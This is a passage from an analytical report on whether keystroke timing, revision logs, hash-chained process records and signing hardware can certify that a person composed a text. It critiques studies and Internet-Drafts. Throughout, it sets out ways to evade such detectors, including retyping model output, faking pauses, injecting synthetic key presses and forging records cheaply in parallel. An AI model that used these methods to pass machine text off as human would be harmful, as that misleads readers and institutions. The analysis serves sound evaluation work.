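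### Typing out a model's text

Copy typing requires no forgery, because a person really does type the text, so the timing is real. A keyboard with secure hardware that signed the time of every key press would stop most timing forgery, but it would not detect copy typing like the student's in Case 1.

Condrey used Kundu and colleagues' recordings of 34 sessions in which students transcribed ChatGPT's answers and 37 in which students composed text. All 34 transcriptions passed the 0.27 threshold, but with so few sessions, the true pass rate could be as low as 90%. Another 845 transcriptions from two collections, most typed on phones, also passed, although none were of text written by a model.

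The perfect pass rate is less informative than it looks, because the 0.27 threshold was meant to separate people from a crude program, and a student who is copying is a person. Premise 4 depends on how much copying and composing differ from each other, and Condrey reports an effect size of only 0.14 for that difference. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average coefficients of the two groups were therefore about a seventh of a standard deviation apart, and the groups overlapped almost completely.

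This estimate is also uncertain. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. The estimate also describes only one measure, the coefficient of variation, which discards nearly everything that distinguished the two conditions. The full log and the text together retained a good deal of that information. When Mehta and colleagues analysed transcriptions by what appear to be the same 34 students, LightGBM's error rates were 4% and 12%. They did not establish how much of LightGBM's success came from the typing and how much from the generative model's vocabulary and spelling. They also did not say whether the same students appeared in both the training and the test data.

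Writing that mixes a person's text with a model's is even harder to identify from typing rhythm. Condrey looked at 1,446 sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, as they wrote. Those who accepted at least half of the suggestions had an average coefficient of 1.25, compared with 1.17 for those who accepted fewer. Both averages were higher than that of people writing alone. A plausible reason is that people stop typing to read suggestions, and pausing to read makes the intervals uneven just as pausing to think does.

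### The argument that timing cannot show who composed a text

Condrey goes further and argues that timing alone cannot show whether the typist composed a text, however good the detector is. The argument makes three assumptions:

- **Timing only.** The detector sees when the keys went down, but not what the typist was thinking or looking at.
- **Motor independence.** For a given typist and a given series of characters, the intervals follow the same distribution whether the typist composed the text or copied it.
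- **Same characters.** The copier types the same series of characters that a genuine author would have typed.

The conclusion is that timing contains no information about origin. In symbols:

I(f(τ); P | s, M) = 0

Here τ is the timing of the keystrokes, f(τ) is anything a detector calculates from that timing, and P is whether the typist composed or copied the text. The characters in the text are s, and M is the typist's usual way of typing. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

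Suppose a student copies half of her essays and composes the other half, and in one essay she pauses for 540 milliseconds before the word "however". If she is equally likely to pause that long in either case, the chance that she composed the essay is still 50%. Under motor independence, the same is true of every series of intervals she could produce. A detector that calculates averages, finds bursts, or feeds the intervals to a neural network can't do any better, because no calculation can create information that its input lacks, a principle known as the data processing inequality.

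The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on motor independence, the assumption that composing and copying produce the same timing. Assuming this is very nearly the same as assuming that timing can't tell them apart. Condrey acknowledges that the assumption isn't true, calling it idealised and reporting an effect size of about 1.28 between composing and copying fixed phrases.

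The study then argues that differences of this size are too small to be of use. It uses the same calculation as the EEG example in the previous section, with two equally common groups, normally distributed scores and a threshold halfway between the averages. Each average is then d/2 standard deviations from the threshold, and the share of sessions on the wrong side is

minimum error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of cases below a given value. For d = 1.28 the minimum error is Φ(−0.64), or 26.1%. For d = 0.14 it is Φ(−0.07), or 47.2%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With 100 composed and 100 copied essays, even the larger difference would lead to about 26 wrong decisions in each group.

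The arithmetic is right, but neither input is well supported. Condrey credits the figure of 1.28 to Kundu and colleagues, but it does not appear in their paper. The figure of 0.14 comes from the 71 student sessions, and the minimum error would be 38% if the true value were at the upper end of the confidence interval. In the same sessions, a simple classifier that used only the coefficient had an error rate of 39.4%, which is below the supposed minimum of 47.2%, although the difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

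A more serious problem is that Condrey treats the formula as a limit on timing detectors in general, when it gives the minimum error for only one measure. A detector can reduce its error by combining several weak measures. With four independent measures, each with an effect size of 1.28, the combined effect size would be 2.56 (1.28 × √4) and the minimum error would fall from 26% to 10%. Real timing measures overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but Roh and colleagues used a large set of timing features to recognise nearly all transcriptions, which a detector limited to an error of 26% could not do.

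Their experiment does not fully test motor independence, because the students typed different texts in each condition, and ChatGPT's longer or less familiar words may have caused some of the difference in timing. The Stony Brook data provide a better test, since the same people composed a text and then copied it, typing roughly the same words both times. If motor independence held, a timing detector should have done no better than guessing. In the study by Kundu and colleagues, TypeNet was right 81% of the time. However, its input also included which keys people pressed, including backspace, so corrections may account for part of its success.

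In a later paper, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) reports that complex content slows people down much more when they compose than when they transcribe, and that seven keystroke features gave an AUC of 0.83 for writers outside the training data. These results are further evidence that timing carries some information about origin and that the strict theorem describes a case that doesn't occur in practice.

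Typing rhythm still provides some evidence, but an AUC of 0.83 is far too low to certify or accuse somebody, and the better results come from laboratories in which nobody was trying to deceive the detector. The January study concludes that timing is insufficient and recommends other evidence, such as revision history or questions to the writer during the session. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company that sells process attestation. That commercial interest is no reason to reject the study's calculations, but it is a reason to check how the study describes rival systems, and some of those descriptions are wrong.

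### Copying outside the laboratory

The students in these experiments didn't need to hide their copying, because a researcher had asked them to do it. A student in Case 1 would want to avoid detection, and could pause before sentences, retype a phrase or change some of the wording. Roh and colleagues accept that people can deliberately change short and medium pauses, but expect revisions and the overall irregularity of the typing to be harder to disguise. They may be right, but none of the experiments asked people to copy a text while typing as if they were composing it, which is the test that matters most for premise 4. Detection rates fell when students had to think about the wording as they paraphrased, which suggests that disguised copying would also be harder to detect.

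It is easier to estimate how many honest writers a detector would wrongly reject. Suppose that 900 students compose their answers and 100 transcribe a model's. The best timing classifier in the Korean study recognised 95% of genuine sets and every transcribed one. A detector that performed as well would reject all 100 copiers and about 43 honest students, so 30% of those rejected would be honest. If the 100 had paraphrased the model's answers instead, up to 17 of them would have passed.

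Some honest writers would fail without having used a model. A novelist who drafts by hand and then types up the manuscript is copying, and so is a student who tidies up an essay by retyping it. The "assisted" examples in the Stony Brook data were people's own words, so a detector trained on them learns to reject this behaviour. The secretary in Case 2 would probably also look like a copier, because someone else chooses the words. In each case, the detector would correctly find that the typist wasn't composing at the keyboard, but the issuer would be wrong to conclude from this that a model had written the text.

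Rajesh Kumar co-authored all three laboratory studies of ChatGPT users. Ferlazzo (2026), in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, reports that Kumar does not consider the method ready to decide misconduct cases by itself and wants to test it outside the laboratory. In his own courses, Kumar restricts copying and pasting. This blocks the quickest way to hand in a chatbot's essay, but a student can still type the essay out.

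## Evidence that a person composed the words

A keystroke log records timing and also which words a writer deleted, replaced or inserted into earlier paragraphs. These revisions are more direct evidence of who originated the content (premise 4) than timing is, because someone who copies a finished text has little reason to revise it.

### How composing differs from copying

In *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, Hao and Fauss (2024) divide composing into four activities: proposing ideas, putting them into words, typing the words and evaluating the result. Someone copying a text can skip the first two and has less to evaluate. Both authors work for ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test.

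According to Deane and colleagues, in *Writing Process Behavioral Analysis*, people pause at word and sentence boundaries when drafting and sometimes jump back to rephrase their latest sentence. When editing, they pause for a long time, jump to another part of the text and type little. A person who composes both drafts of a text may therefore produce very different typing logs for the first and the second.

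Crossley, Holmes and colleagues compared composing with copying in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024). They took 500 above-average argumentative essays that crowd workers had composed within 30 minutes, and had other workers copy them word for word from the screen.

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
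| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

The copyists paused more often in the middle of words, probably because they could remember only a little of the source at a time. A classifier that combined 65 measures correctly classified 297 of 300 essays not used to train it.

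In the experiments with ChatGPT's answers, unfamiliar words could have caused some of the difference in typing. Here both groups produced the same essays, so vocabulary can't explain the result. But different people composed and copied the essays, and the team recruited the two groups at different times under slightly different conditions, so some of the gap may reflect who they were. The copyists also had instructions to copy exactly and no reason to hide that they were copying.

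The paper is inconsistent about the three errors. Its table shows one genuine essay classified as copied, but its discussion describes two. Those two writers each made three insertions or fewer, and one deleted nothing. Crossley and colleagues suggest that the writers may have planned carefully and typed fluently, or may have used GPT-3, which was already available. The researchers could not tell which, so even they could not settle premise 4 from the logs they had collected.

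Hao and Fauss cite ETS studies that distinguished copying from drafting with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and over 90% in large-scale assessments. Even at 90% accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 2% of 100,000 candidates copy and the detector classifies 90% of each group correctly, it would catch 1,800 copiers and flag 9,800 honest candidates.

### Pauses before difficult passages

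Condrey's paper on cognitive signatures proposes measuring how strongly the difficulty of each passage correlates with the length of the pause before it. Software scores the difficulty, for example by how predictable the words are. Unlike a copyist, a person who is composing has to work out the difficult passages and so should hesitate before them.

Suppose five sentences have difficulty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a writer pauses for 2, 1, 4, 1 and 4 seconds before them, the correlation between difficulty and pause length is 0.42. If a copyist pauses for 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 seconds, the correlation is zero. The correlation depends on how a person's pauses differ from each other, so typing slowly throughout does not lower it.

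Condrey puts the average correlation at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and 0.02 to 0.12 for copying, and estimates that a detector would be right 85% to 95% of the time. Condrey presents that accuracy as a theoretical bound, and all these numbers combine data from separate collections in which different people did different tasks. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the paper's measured AUC of 0.83 corresponds to about 75% accuracy, well below the estimate.

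Some copyists would also produce the composer's pattern without trying. Condrey notes that people writing in a second language hesitate over difficult words, which may raise the correlation even when they are copying.

A deliberate copyist would have to pause in the right places. Condrey estimates that analysing, memorising and rehearsing a 1,500-word text would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing it, which would remove the incentive to copy. Nobody has measured this. Software could do the analysis, and a copyist with a second screen would not need to memorise anything. A student who could not have written the essay might still accept an hour of rehearsal. The estimate also assumes that a person does the typing. Software that forges typing rhythms has access to the text and could in principle match its pauses to the text's difficulty.

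### The revision test

Condrey's zero-knowledge system also includes a test based on revision. The paper gives a revision ratio of 0.23 for composing and 0.02 for copying. With the threshold at 0.08, the test wrongly rejects 4.1% of genuine writers and accepts 6.3% of copyists.

Condrey takes both ratios from ScholaWrite, a collection of academic writing logs, and says that it covers 143 students. But *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 10 graduate students who worked on five research papers over four months, and Condrey's own paper on cognitive signatures also gives 10. With so few writers, one person with unusual habits could change the false rejection rate considerably. Even among the five papers, revision ranged from 30 to 68 words deleted for every 100 added.

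The copying figures have an even weaker basis. Le and colleagues describe no copying task, so it is unclear where the ratio of 0.02 came from. Condrey simulated the adversaries by taking text from a model and synthesising key presses for it, so the 6.3% does not measure how often real copyists would pass. The copyists that Crossley and colleagues recorded still made an average of 52 revisions per essay, compared with 126 for the composers. A test that counts revisions would have to separate changes of meaning from corrected typing errors.

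Condrey cites the 4.1% figure in response to the concern that the test would reject honest people who type up their own handwritten drafts. But the ScholaWrite students drafted in an online editor, so the figure doesn't address that concern.

### Where the writer looks

Eye movements might show whether a typist is reading from a source. In *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, Torrance and co-workers report that adults composing argumentative essays looked back at their existing text before 45% of the keystrokes that began a sentence, 12% of those that began a word and 5% of those within a word. Looking back therefore follows the structure of the text, as pauses do.

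Only a handful of studies have measured where writers look in their own text, partly because the text moves on the screen as the writer changes it, so software has to combine the gaze position with the keystroke log to work out which word the writer was looking at. Torrance's figures describe only composing, and a test would also need the corresponding figures for copying.

Condrey expects a copyist's gaze to move steadily along the source, but leaves open whether this pattern would be visible if the typist copied from a phone under the desk or typed a memorised paragraph. An honest writer also looks away, at notes or a book. The paralysed writer in Case 3 may be selecting letters with eye movements, so those movements would not show normal rereading.

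### Replaying a document's history

Several products let a reader replay a document's editing history. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a traceable environment for writing with a model, explains that these products can show that text appeared over time, or that a writer typed, pasted or generated parts of it. The environment's certificates carry a digital signature so that readers can detect later changes to certain fields, but the signature is no evidence that the writer composed the recorded text. The company TypingDNA sells a "Retype Detection" service that estimates whether somebody composed a text or retyped it, and recommends samples of at least 400 characters.

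Large pastes are easy to detect in an edit history. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, simulated 400 sessions in which a writer pastes in nearly the whole document and then edits it lightly. Their detector caught almost all of them and flagged only one of 1,447 real sessions. When they simulated pasting in smaller chunks, it caught 82.5% of the sessions. They acknowledge that someone who retyped the text at a natural pace would evade detectors that use timing alone.

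An innocent writer can also produce a writing history that looks like pasting. Davalos and Zhang list dictation, templates and drafting in a different editor among the possible reasons. They conclude that a flag can be a reason to talk with a student but can't establish misconduct.

There is little direct evidence on forged revision histories. Condrey argues that convincing revisions are harder to fake than timing, and calls for a dataset of people who copy text while deliberately adding false revisions. Work on writing assistants gives some reason to doubt that argument. Le and colleagues trained language models on the ScholaWrite logs, and the models then alternated between planning, drafting and revising in a more human-like way, although their prose still had weaknesses. Such a model actually revises its draft, so the history could record real revisions even though no person made them.

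Composing some passages and pasting in others is easier than forging a whole writing history. Condrey concedes that the zero-knowledge system can't reliably detect this mixture, because a single paste resembles an unusually large revision.

### Code and drawings

Programmers treat a model's suggestions differently than essayists do. Davalos and Zhang also analysed records of people completing short programming tasks with an AI assistant. Only 14% of the automatic suggestions that the programmers accepted remained intact in the final code, and 62% disappeared. In the writing sessions, 93% of the model's characters remained. Changing a single line stops a code suggestion from counting as intact, so the two measures are not equivalent, but the contrast is large.

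One possible reason is that code has to run, so the programmer finds mistakes and has to fix them. Heavy reworking is evidence that a person engaged with the code, but it is weaker evidence that the person designed the solution, because a programmer can fix every line of a model's design.

An illustrator may offer a time-lapse video of the canvas as proof of how a digital drawing was made, much as a writer may offer a keystroke log. On its own, the video is weaker evidence than a log, because a generative model could in principle produce it from the finished picture. The illustrator would therefore need to show where the video came from, as well as where the drawing came from. Even a genuine time-lapse doesn't prove that the illustrator composed the picture, because a person can trace or repaint a generated image by hand, just as a typist can copy generated text.

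### Questioning the writer

An examiner can also ask the writer about the work, as researchers who study writing already do. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) describes writers who think aloud as they work or explain their process afterwards. Hsieh and Ohta (2026), in *Second Language Writing Processes in the TOEFL iBT® Test*, combined eye-tracking and keystroke logs with stimulated recall, in which people comment on a record of their session. Volunteers in such studies have little reason to lie, unlike a student under suspicion.

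Condrey suggests interrupting the session with short questions, such as why the writer chose a particular example. Somebody who has not absorbed the text should answer more slowly and less coherently. Condrey did not test this, and warns that interruptions may harm the writing and alter the typing pattern that the system measures.

Good answers to questions about a text show that a person understands it, but she may not have written it. A student can study a chatbot's essay until she can defend every sentence, and if nobody is supervising, a model can supply the answers too. Poor answers are also ambiguous, because an honest writer may be nervous or may have forgotten why he chose an example six months ago.

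Questioning helps in some cases where evidence from typing fails. The novelist in Case 2 can probably explain why a character had to die, while the secretary who typed the chapter may not know. The paralysed writer can answer without pressing a key. How useful the answers are depends on what the certificate is for. A university mainly wants to know what a student has learned, so a test of understanding may serve it better than proof of origination, but a publisher that promises readers a human-written novel needs that proof.

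### When a person and a model both contribute

Many writers both compose and copy, but the evidence so far treats the two as alternatives. The GPT-3 sessions that Condrey analysed come from CoAuthor, a collection of stories and essays by 63 writers. Typing in those sessions stayed human-like however many of GPT-3's suggestions the writers accepted.

Davalos and Zhang replayed the sessions and tracked the origin of every character. The writers later deleted 7.2% of the characters that came from the model and 9.6% of their own. They typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, which suggests that they were reading it. They may have deleted so little of the model's text because they accepted it uncritically, or because they accepted only suggestions they already liked. Davalos and Zhang consider both explanations possible, and the log doesn't show which is right.

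The log showed which words were the model's only because the text editor supplied the suggestions and labelled them. If the writers had typed in phrases from a chatbot on a phone, the log would have recorded those words as their own.

The order of contributions also matters. *Humanly* distinguishes a person's draft that a model polishes from a model's draft that a person edits, and notes that a detector can't tell from the final text which of these happened. A complete history of the writing would show whether the person or the model wrote the first draft.

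Even a complete history would not resolve Case 5, because it would not show where the argument came from if the writer read the model's outline elsewhere.

### Whether "human-authored" can be a yes-or-no property

Supporters of a yes-or-no label can point out that institutions have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a paper or allow a post on a website. The law sets an age of adulthood although people mature gradually, and few people would call that cutoff useless just because it is partly arbitrary. Similarly, an issuer could define "human-authored" as text for which a model supplied no wording, or less than some fixed share. Writers would know the rule in advance, and readers would know what the label meant.

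Opponents reply that authorship, unlike age, is not a single quantity. Suppose a model supplied 300 words of each of two 1,000-word essays. In the first essay, those words summarise familiar background, and in the second, they state the thesis and the conclusion. Any threshold based on the share of words treats the essays alike, although most readers would say that the second author contributed less. The writer in Case 5 gets a perfect score on the same measure. A fixed threshold also rewards people for rewording just enough sentences to get under it.

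The opponents are right that "human-authored" has no definite meaning until the issuer decides which contributions count, and a university, a publisher and a website may reasonably decide differently. Their objection does not apply to narrower statements such as "No model supplied any of the wording", which is either true or false, though it may be hard to establish which.

A certificate could instead list who supplied the outline, the wording and the revisions. Readers would have to interpret the list themselves, making it much less convenient than a label. The issuer would also need evidence for each entry. A log can support the entries for wording and revisions, at least when the writer makes no effort to falsify it. The issuer would usually have to take the writer's word about who supplied the outline.

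## Tying a recording to a particular work

A log of typing and revisions is an ordinary computer file, so its owner can edit it or attach it to a different text. Premise 3 requires a link between the recording and the work that others can verify. Cryptography can provide much of that link, but it is less able to show that the recording is genuine (premise 2).

### Building a process record

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. A widely used hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit number. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. Anyone who has the hash of an essay can therefore check later whether a file is exactly that essay.

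One hash identifies the finished text but contains nothing about how it came to exist. A process record therefore takes a series of hashes as the text grows. Suppose a writer works for an hour and the software makes a checkpoint every 30 seconds, or 120 in all. At each checkpoint, the software:

1. hashes the document as it stands
2. summarises the typing since the last checkpoint, for example by counting how many intervals fell into each range of lengths
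3. combines both with the hash of the previous checkpoint
4. runs a computation on the result that nobody can hurry, and hashes the outcome

In a simplified form, checkpoint n is

sₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, H(Dₙ), Tₙ)

cₙ = H(sₙ, delay(sₙ))

where H is the hash function, Dₙ the document, Tₙ the typing summary and cₙ the hash of the whole checkpoint. Each checkpoint's hash goes into the next, which makes the record a chain. If somebody changes one word of the document at checkpoint 40, c₄₀ changes, and so does every later hash up to c₁₂₀.

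The simplest delay applies the hash function repeatedly to its own output. Each step needs the previous step's result, so a second processor can't start in the middle. On a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second, 200 million steps take 20 seconds, and they can run in the background while the writer keeps working. Checking the result by repeating every step would be slow, so designers often use a verifiable delay function, which also produces a short proof that a checker can verify quickly.

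### What the record proves

A valid record establishes the order of the checkpoints, since nobody can compute checkpoint 41 without the hash of checkpoint 40. It also establishes a minimum time for producing them. With a 20-second delay for each, the 120 checkpoints take at least 40 minutes to compute on a machine of the assumed speed.

The chain also reveals later edits to the record, unless the author recomputes every checkpoint from the edit onward. Changing checkpoint 40, for example, means recomputing it and the 80 that follow, which takes 27 minutes (81 × 20 seconds) and produces another valid chain. Depositing the final hash with a timestamping service prevents such changes after the deposit, but not before it. The deposit also supplies a date, since the chain measures only durations.

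None of this shows that a person supplied the input. If an AI agent writes the essay and another program generates fake typing intervals, the software will hash both, and the chain will be as valid as one made from a person's typing.

The chain shows that the software had both the recorded typing and the text before the delay began, but not that the typing produced the text. A writer could record the intervals between her key presses while composing a diary entry, then have software combine them with a model's essay of about the same length. If the record contained every key press, a checker could detect the mismatch by replaying the keys to see whether they produce the essay. But such a record would also reveal everything the writer typed and deleted.

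The minimum time applies to each session separately. A forger with two processors can't finish one chain in half the time, but can run two chains at once. If a processor core costs five cents an hour to rent, 1,000 forged records run in parallel would cost about $33 and be ready in 40 minutes. The delay would therefore add little to the cost of flooding a website with automated posts. A student who needs only one record can leave the computer running overnight.

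A hash matches only the exact file it was computed from, which also limits what the record covers. If the publisher corrects a comma, the printed text no longer matches the final checkpoint, so the record covers only the file that the author submitted. To link the published book to the record, the publisher would have to keep the original file or extend the chain to cover the editing.

### The Proof of Process drafts

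The most detailed public design of this kind is a series of Internet-Drafts by Condrey. *Proof of Process* (2026) describes checkpoints much like those above. According to Condrey, the cryptography guarantees the order of the checkpoints, the minimum time elapsed, the integrity of the chain, and that the software had the typing data before it started the next delay. A checker might infer other things, such as whether one continuous source produced the typing, but the cryptography doesn't guarantee them.

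In the abstract of this February draft, Condrey makes a much stronger claim, that the mechanisms let a checker "cryptographically distinguish between human-generated keystrokes, algorithmic generation, and copy-paste operations". But "Human vs. AI" classification is the first item in the draft's list of excluded claims. Condrey explains there that irregular typing is "consistent with human input" but is not "proven human thought". He also excludes verdicts on cheating and, unless the record has an outside proof of identity, statements about who the author is.

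The two passages don't fully agree even if the abstract is about who pressed the keys and the exclusion is about who did the thinking, because "consistent with human input" is a weaker claim about key presses than a cryptographic distinction. The draft also lists an "AI-composite-score" among the results that a checker can report, which seems to conflict with the exclusion. The first version, which the IETF's *I-D Action* announced earlier in February, had a more modest abstract, in which Condrey stated that the framework did not address AI detection and would make forgery expensive, not impossible.

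The project's page at a Linux Foundation laboratory, LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof-of-Process*, advertises "cryptographic verification that digital actions originated from human cognitive processes", which is the claim the draft excludes. A university that read only this page could easily take a valid record as proof that a student composed the essay.

A companion draft, also titled *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), sets out how a checker should examine a record. The checker verifies the hashes and delays, confirms that the last checkpoint matches the submitted document, and then analyses any typing data. The most basic type of record has none, so the checker skips this step and adds a warning.

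One of the typing checks requires at least 3 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, per interval between keystrokes. Under Condrey's suggested method, this means that no single interval length may account for more than one in eight intervals. The crude program in Condrey's experiments, which pressed keys 30 to 80 milliseconds apart, would pass easily, with 5.7 bits (log₂ 51) if it chose evenly among the 51 whole-millisecond values. A separate check for patternless noise would probably catch that program, but not necessarily one that imitates human rhythm.

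To detect copy typing, the draft requires a correlation of at least 0.2 between a passage's difficulty and the typist's speed. A checker can't calculate this from hashes, so the author would have to hand over the text or let software on the author's own computer do the calculation. The draft also uses the abbreviation CLC first for this correlation and later for a "Compositional Lyapunov Coefficient", which measures how quickly the complexity of the writing changes. As a result, two companies could follow the draft and run different tests.

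### The price of a forgery

Condrey proposes that every result should include an estimate of what a forgery would cost, so that readers can decide how much to rely on it. The estimate has three parts:

total cost = computing time + convincing typing data + defeating the hardware

For records that rely on software alone, the hardware cost is zero. A checker who can't estimate the price of convincing typing data should set that to zero too. The only remaining cost is computing time, which would be about three cents for the 40-minute chain at the rental price assumed above. Reporting that figure would be honest and more informative than reporting only "verified".

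The computing time is also less certain than it looks. The companion draft accepts a claimed duration between half and three times what a reference computer would need, so the 40-minute chain could have taken 20 minutes. Condrey also says that a forger with k processors might compute the chain up to about √k times faster. With 100 processors, that would cut 40 minutes to about four, although Condrey gives the sum of the claimed durations as the minimum in the same paragraph. The √k figure is an upper limit, and the draft describes no attack that reaches it.

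Condrey (2026), in *PoSME*, proposes a delay that would be harder to speed up. Each step reads the computer's memory at an address that depends on the previous read, so the pace depends on how fast the memory responds, and specialised chips should gain little. Condrey also derives that, for K steps, memory multiplied by time must grow at least in proportion to K², so a forger who uses less memory needs more time. This design would make the minimum time more trustworthy, but that time would be the same for a person's essay and a model's.

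Condrey estimates that defeating a secure chip that signs the record would cost $10,000 to $100,000, or at least $100,000 on specially hardened devices. The lower range covers a whole class of device, however many records are forged. A group that spent $100,000 on one popular laptop model and sold 10,000 false records would break even at $10 per record.

### When the author runs the device

These systems borrow from remote attestation, in which one computer gives another evidence about its own state. A company might use it to check that an employee's laptop runs approved software before letting the laptop onto the network. The employee usually wants the check to work, and the likely attacker is an outsider who has planted malware.

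A certificate of authorship reverses this arrangement. In *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, the March 2026 successor to the first drafts, Condrey explicitly treats the author, who runs the computer, as the main adversary. Condrey compares this to anti-cheating software in games and copy protection for films, which also have to run on machines owned by the people they are meant to restrain.

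This inversion weakens otherwise useful evidence. A checker might want to compare the typing recorded for an essay with the author's usual habits, but the author's own computer collects the earlier samples. If the signing key is held in software, the author could invent the whole history. Condrey therefore tells checkers to treat profiles of an author's typing only as supporting evidence.

Secure hardware helps only when the author can't tamper with it. Even then, it protects the signing key but not the data being signed. A secure chip inside a laptop signs what the writing software passes to it, and that software receives key presses from the operating system. A program that feeds false key presses to the writing software gets a genuine signature on them, much as a fake camera gets a forged face past a liveness test.

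Writers also control what they disclose. The design includes tool receipts, in which an AI tool signs a statement of how much text it supplied. According to the May 2026 version of Condrey's *Cryptographic Proof of Effort (CPoE)*, receipts would distinguish someone who composed 5,000 words from someone who typed 200 words of prompts and edited 300 words of a model's 5,000-word draft. That would help honest writers describe mixed work, but Condrey acknowledges that without receipts, the signals "do not prove that undisclosed AI tools were not used".

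Some negative statements need less trust than others. A checker can verify from the record alone that no single addition exceeded, say, 500 bytes, whereas "nobody pasted from an AI tool" depends on accurate data from the author's computer. However, someone could stay under that limit and still enter nearly 60,000 characters of model text, or about 10,000 words, over 120 checkpoints.

If a university supplies the computers and supervises the room, a student has little chance to feed in false data, and the supervisor can see whether anybody is copying from a phone. Most of the evidence of authorship then comes from the supervisor, and the chain mainly protects the record from tampering after the exam.

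The drafts have no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Condrey asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to pass the work to its remote attestation group in slides, again titled *Proof of Process (PoP)*, for a March 2026 meeting. The IETF's page for the main protocol draft, *Proof of Process (PoP)*, still lists it as an individual submission, now expired and archived, with its last revision in February. The expiry dates on the two renamed versions and on *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)*, a separate draft about the memory-based delay, had also passed by early December 2026. The IETF has not adopted the design, though expiry is not a judgment on it.

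### Hardware that signs key presses

If false key presses can enter between the keyboard and the writing software, an obvious remedy is for the keyboard to sign the real ones. Crowd Supply's *Humanity's Last Keyboard* describes a demonstration model by Seth Raphael with a secure chip in every key. Each chip signs a record of which key the typist pressed, when it went down and when it came up. The typist finishes by pressing a thumb on a fingerprint sensor in the spacebar, and the keyboard puts the text, the typing rhythm and the typist's identity into a web link that anyone can check.

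This would stop software on the computer from faking key presses, so a forger would need to extract a cryptographic key from a chip or build a machine that presses real keys. A student who retypes generated text would still pass, because the key presses and the thumbprint are the student's own.

Checking a proof requires some trust, although Crowd Supply says it requires none. Anyone can check the signature's mathematics, but a valid signature shows only that somebody held the matching secret key, and software can generate millions of such keys. The checker also has to know that this key sits inside a real keyboard, which means trusting the manufacturer or whoever keeps a list of genuine devices. Raphael wants any keyboard maker to be able to adopt the protocol, so the list could become long.

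A cheaper arrangement is a small device that sits between an ordinary keyboard and the computer and signs the keystrokes that pass through it. If data can flow only towards the computer, malware on the computer can't send the device false text to sign. This protects an honest owner well, but a dishonest owner can replace the keyboard with something that imitates one, because the device can't check what is plugged into it.

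Both kinds of hardware have a further difficulty with premise 3, because they sign key presses and not documents. If a writer types a paragraph, moves it with the mouse and accepts a spelling correction, the signed key presses no longer reproduce the finished text. A checker would also need trustworthy records of what the mouse and the editor did. Someone who copies an essay from beginning to end produces key presses that match the document almost perfectly, so a strict matching rule would favour the copyist over a writer who revises.

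### Signing the text or a touch

Lawrence Livermore's proposed system ties the signature to the work more directly by signing the typed text itself. According to the lab, the signature can travel with the text as metadata and can include how long the typing took, its history, and the app used. If someone altered the text or moved the signature to another text, the two would no longer match. If the system can tell pasting from typing, it would presumably not sign a post that a program pasted in.

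LLNL's public description doesn't explain how the system decides that typing is human, so we don't know how well it would resist forged typing. The laboratory lists cheating on essays among the problems the system could detect. It plausibly could if a student pasted the essay in, but if the student retyped the essay by hand, the system would correctly sign it as human-typed.

Touch-based attestation requires much less. In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) proposed it to replace CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The website sends a fresh challenge, the user touches a security key or uses a fingerprint or face sensor, and the device signs the challenge with a secret key built in at the factory. Because the challenge contains a timestamp and details of the browser, a bot can't prepare answers in advance or reuse one elsewhere.

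In a public demonstration with 1,896 sessions, about half of the attempts succeeded. A successful check took 10.6 seconds, roughly half as long as a picture puzzle. The system also protects privacy well because large batches of devices share a signing key. One standard the paper cites requires at least 100,000 devices per batch. But if somebody extracts the key from one device, the website has to reject the whole batch or accept forgeries made with that key.

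Touch attestation stops a program that has no attestation device. Whalen and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can press a touch key, though they consider biometric sensors resistant to this. The larger problem for authorship is that the device signs the website's challenge, not a text. An issuer could put the document's hash into the challenge, which would bind the touch to one file. But the touch would then show only that somebody approved the file, and the person watching an AI agent in Case 4 could do that without having written any of it.

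More frequent touches would be better evidence that a person was present. But each touch takes 10.6 seconds, so touching at all 120 checkpoints would take up 21 minutes of the hour, and a student copying a chatbot's essay could still supply every touch.

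## Privacy and the people wrongly refused

A certificate that satisfies the first four premises could still fail the fifth, that its errors and intrusion into privacy are tolerable. The two harms are connected. A typing log can reveal an illness because the illness changes how a person types, and the same change can put their typing outside the range that a test accepts as human.

### Signs of illness in a typing log

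Parkinson's disease is the best-studied example, because it affects fine finger movements early. Iakovakis, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020), in *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning*, trained neural networks to estimate fine-motor impairment from everyday typing on a phone. In a group examined by doctors, the networks separated 22 early-stage patients from 17 healthy people with an AUC of 0.89. Among 253 people who reported their own health, the AUC was 0.79.

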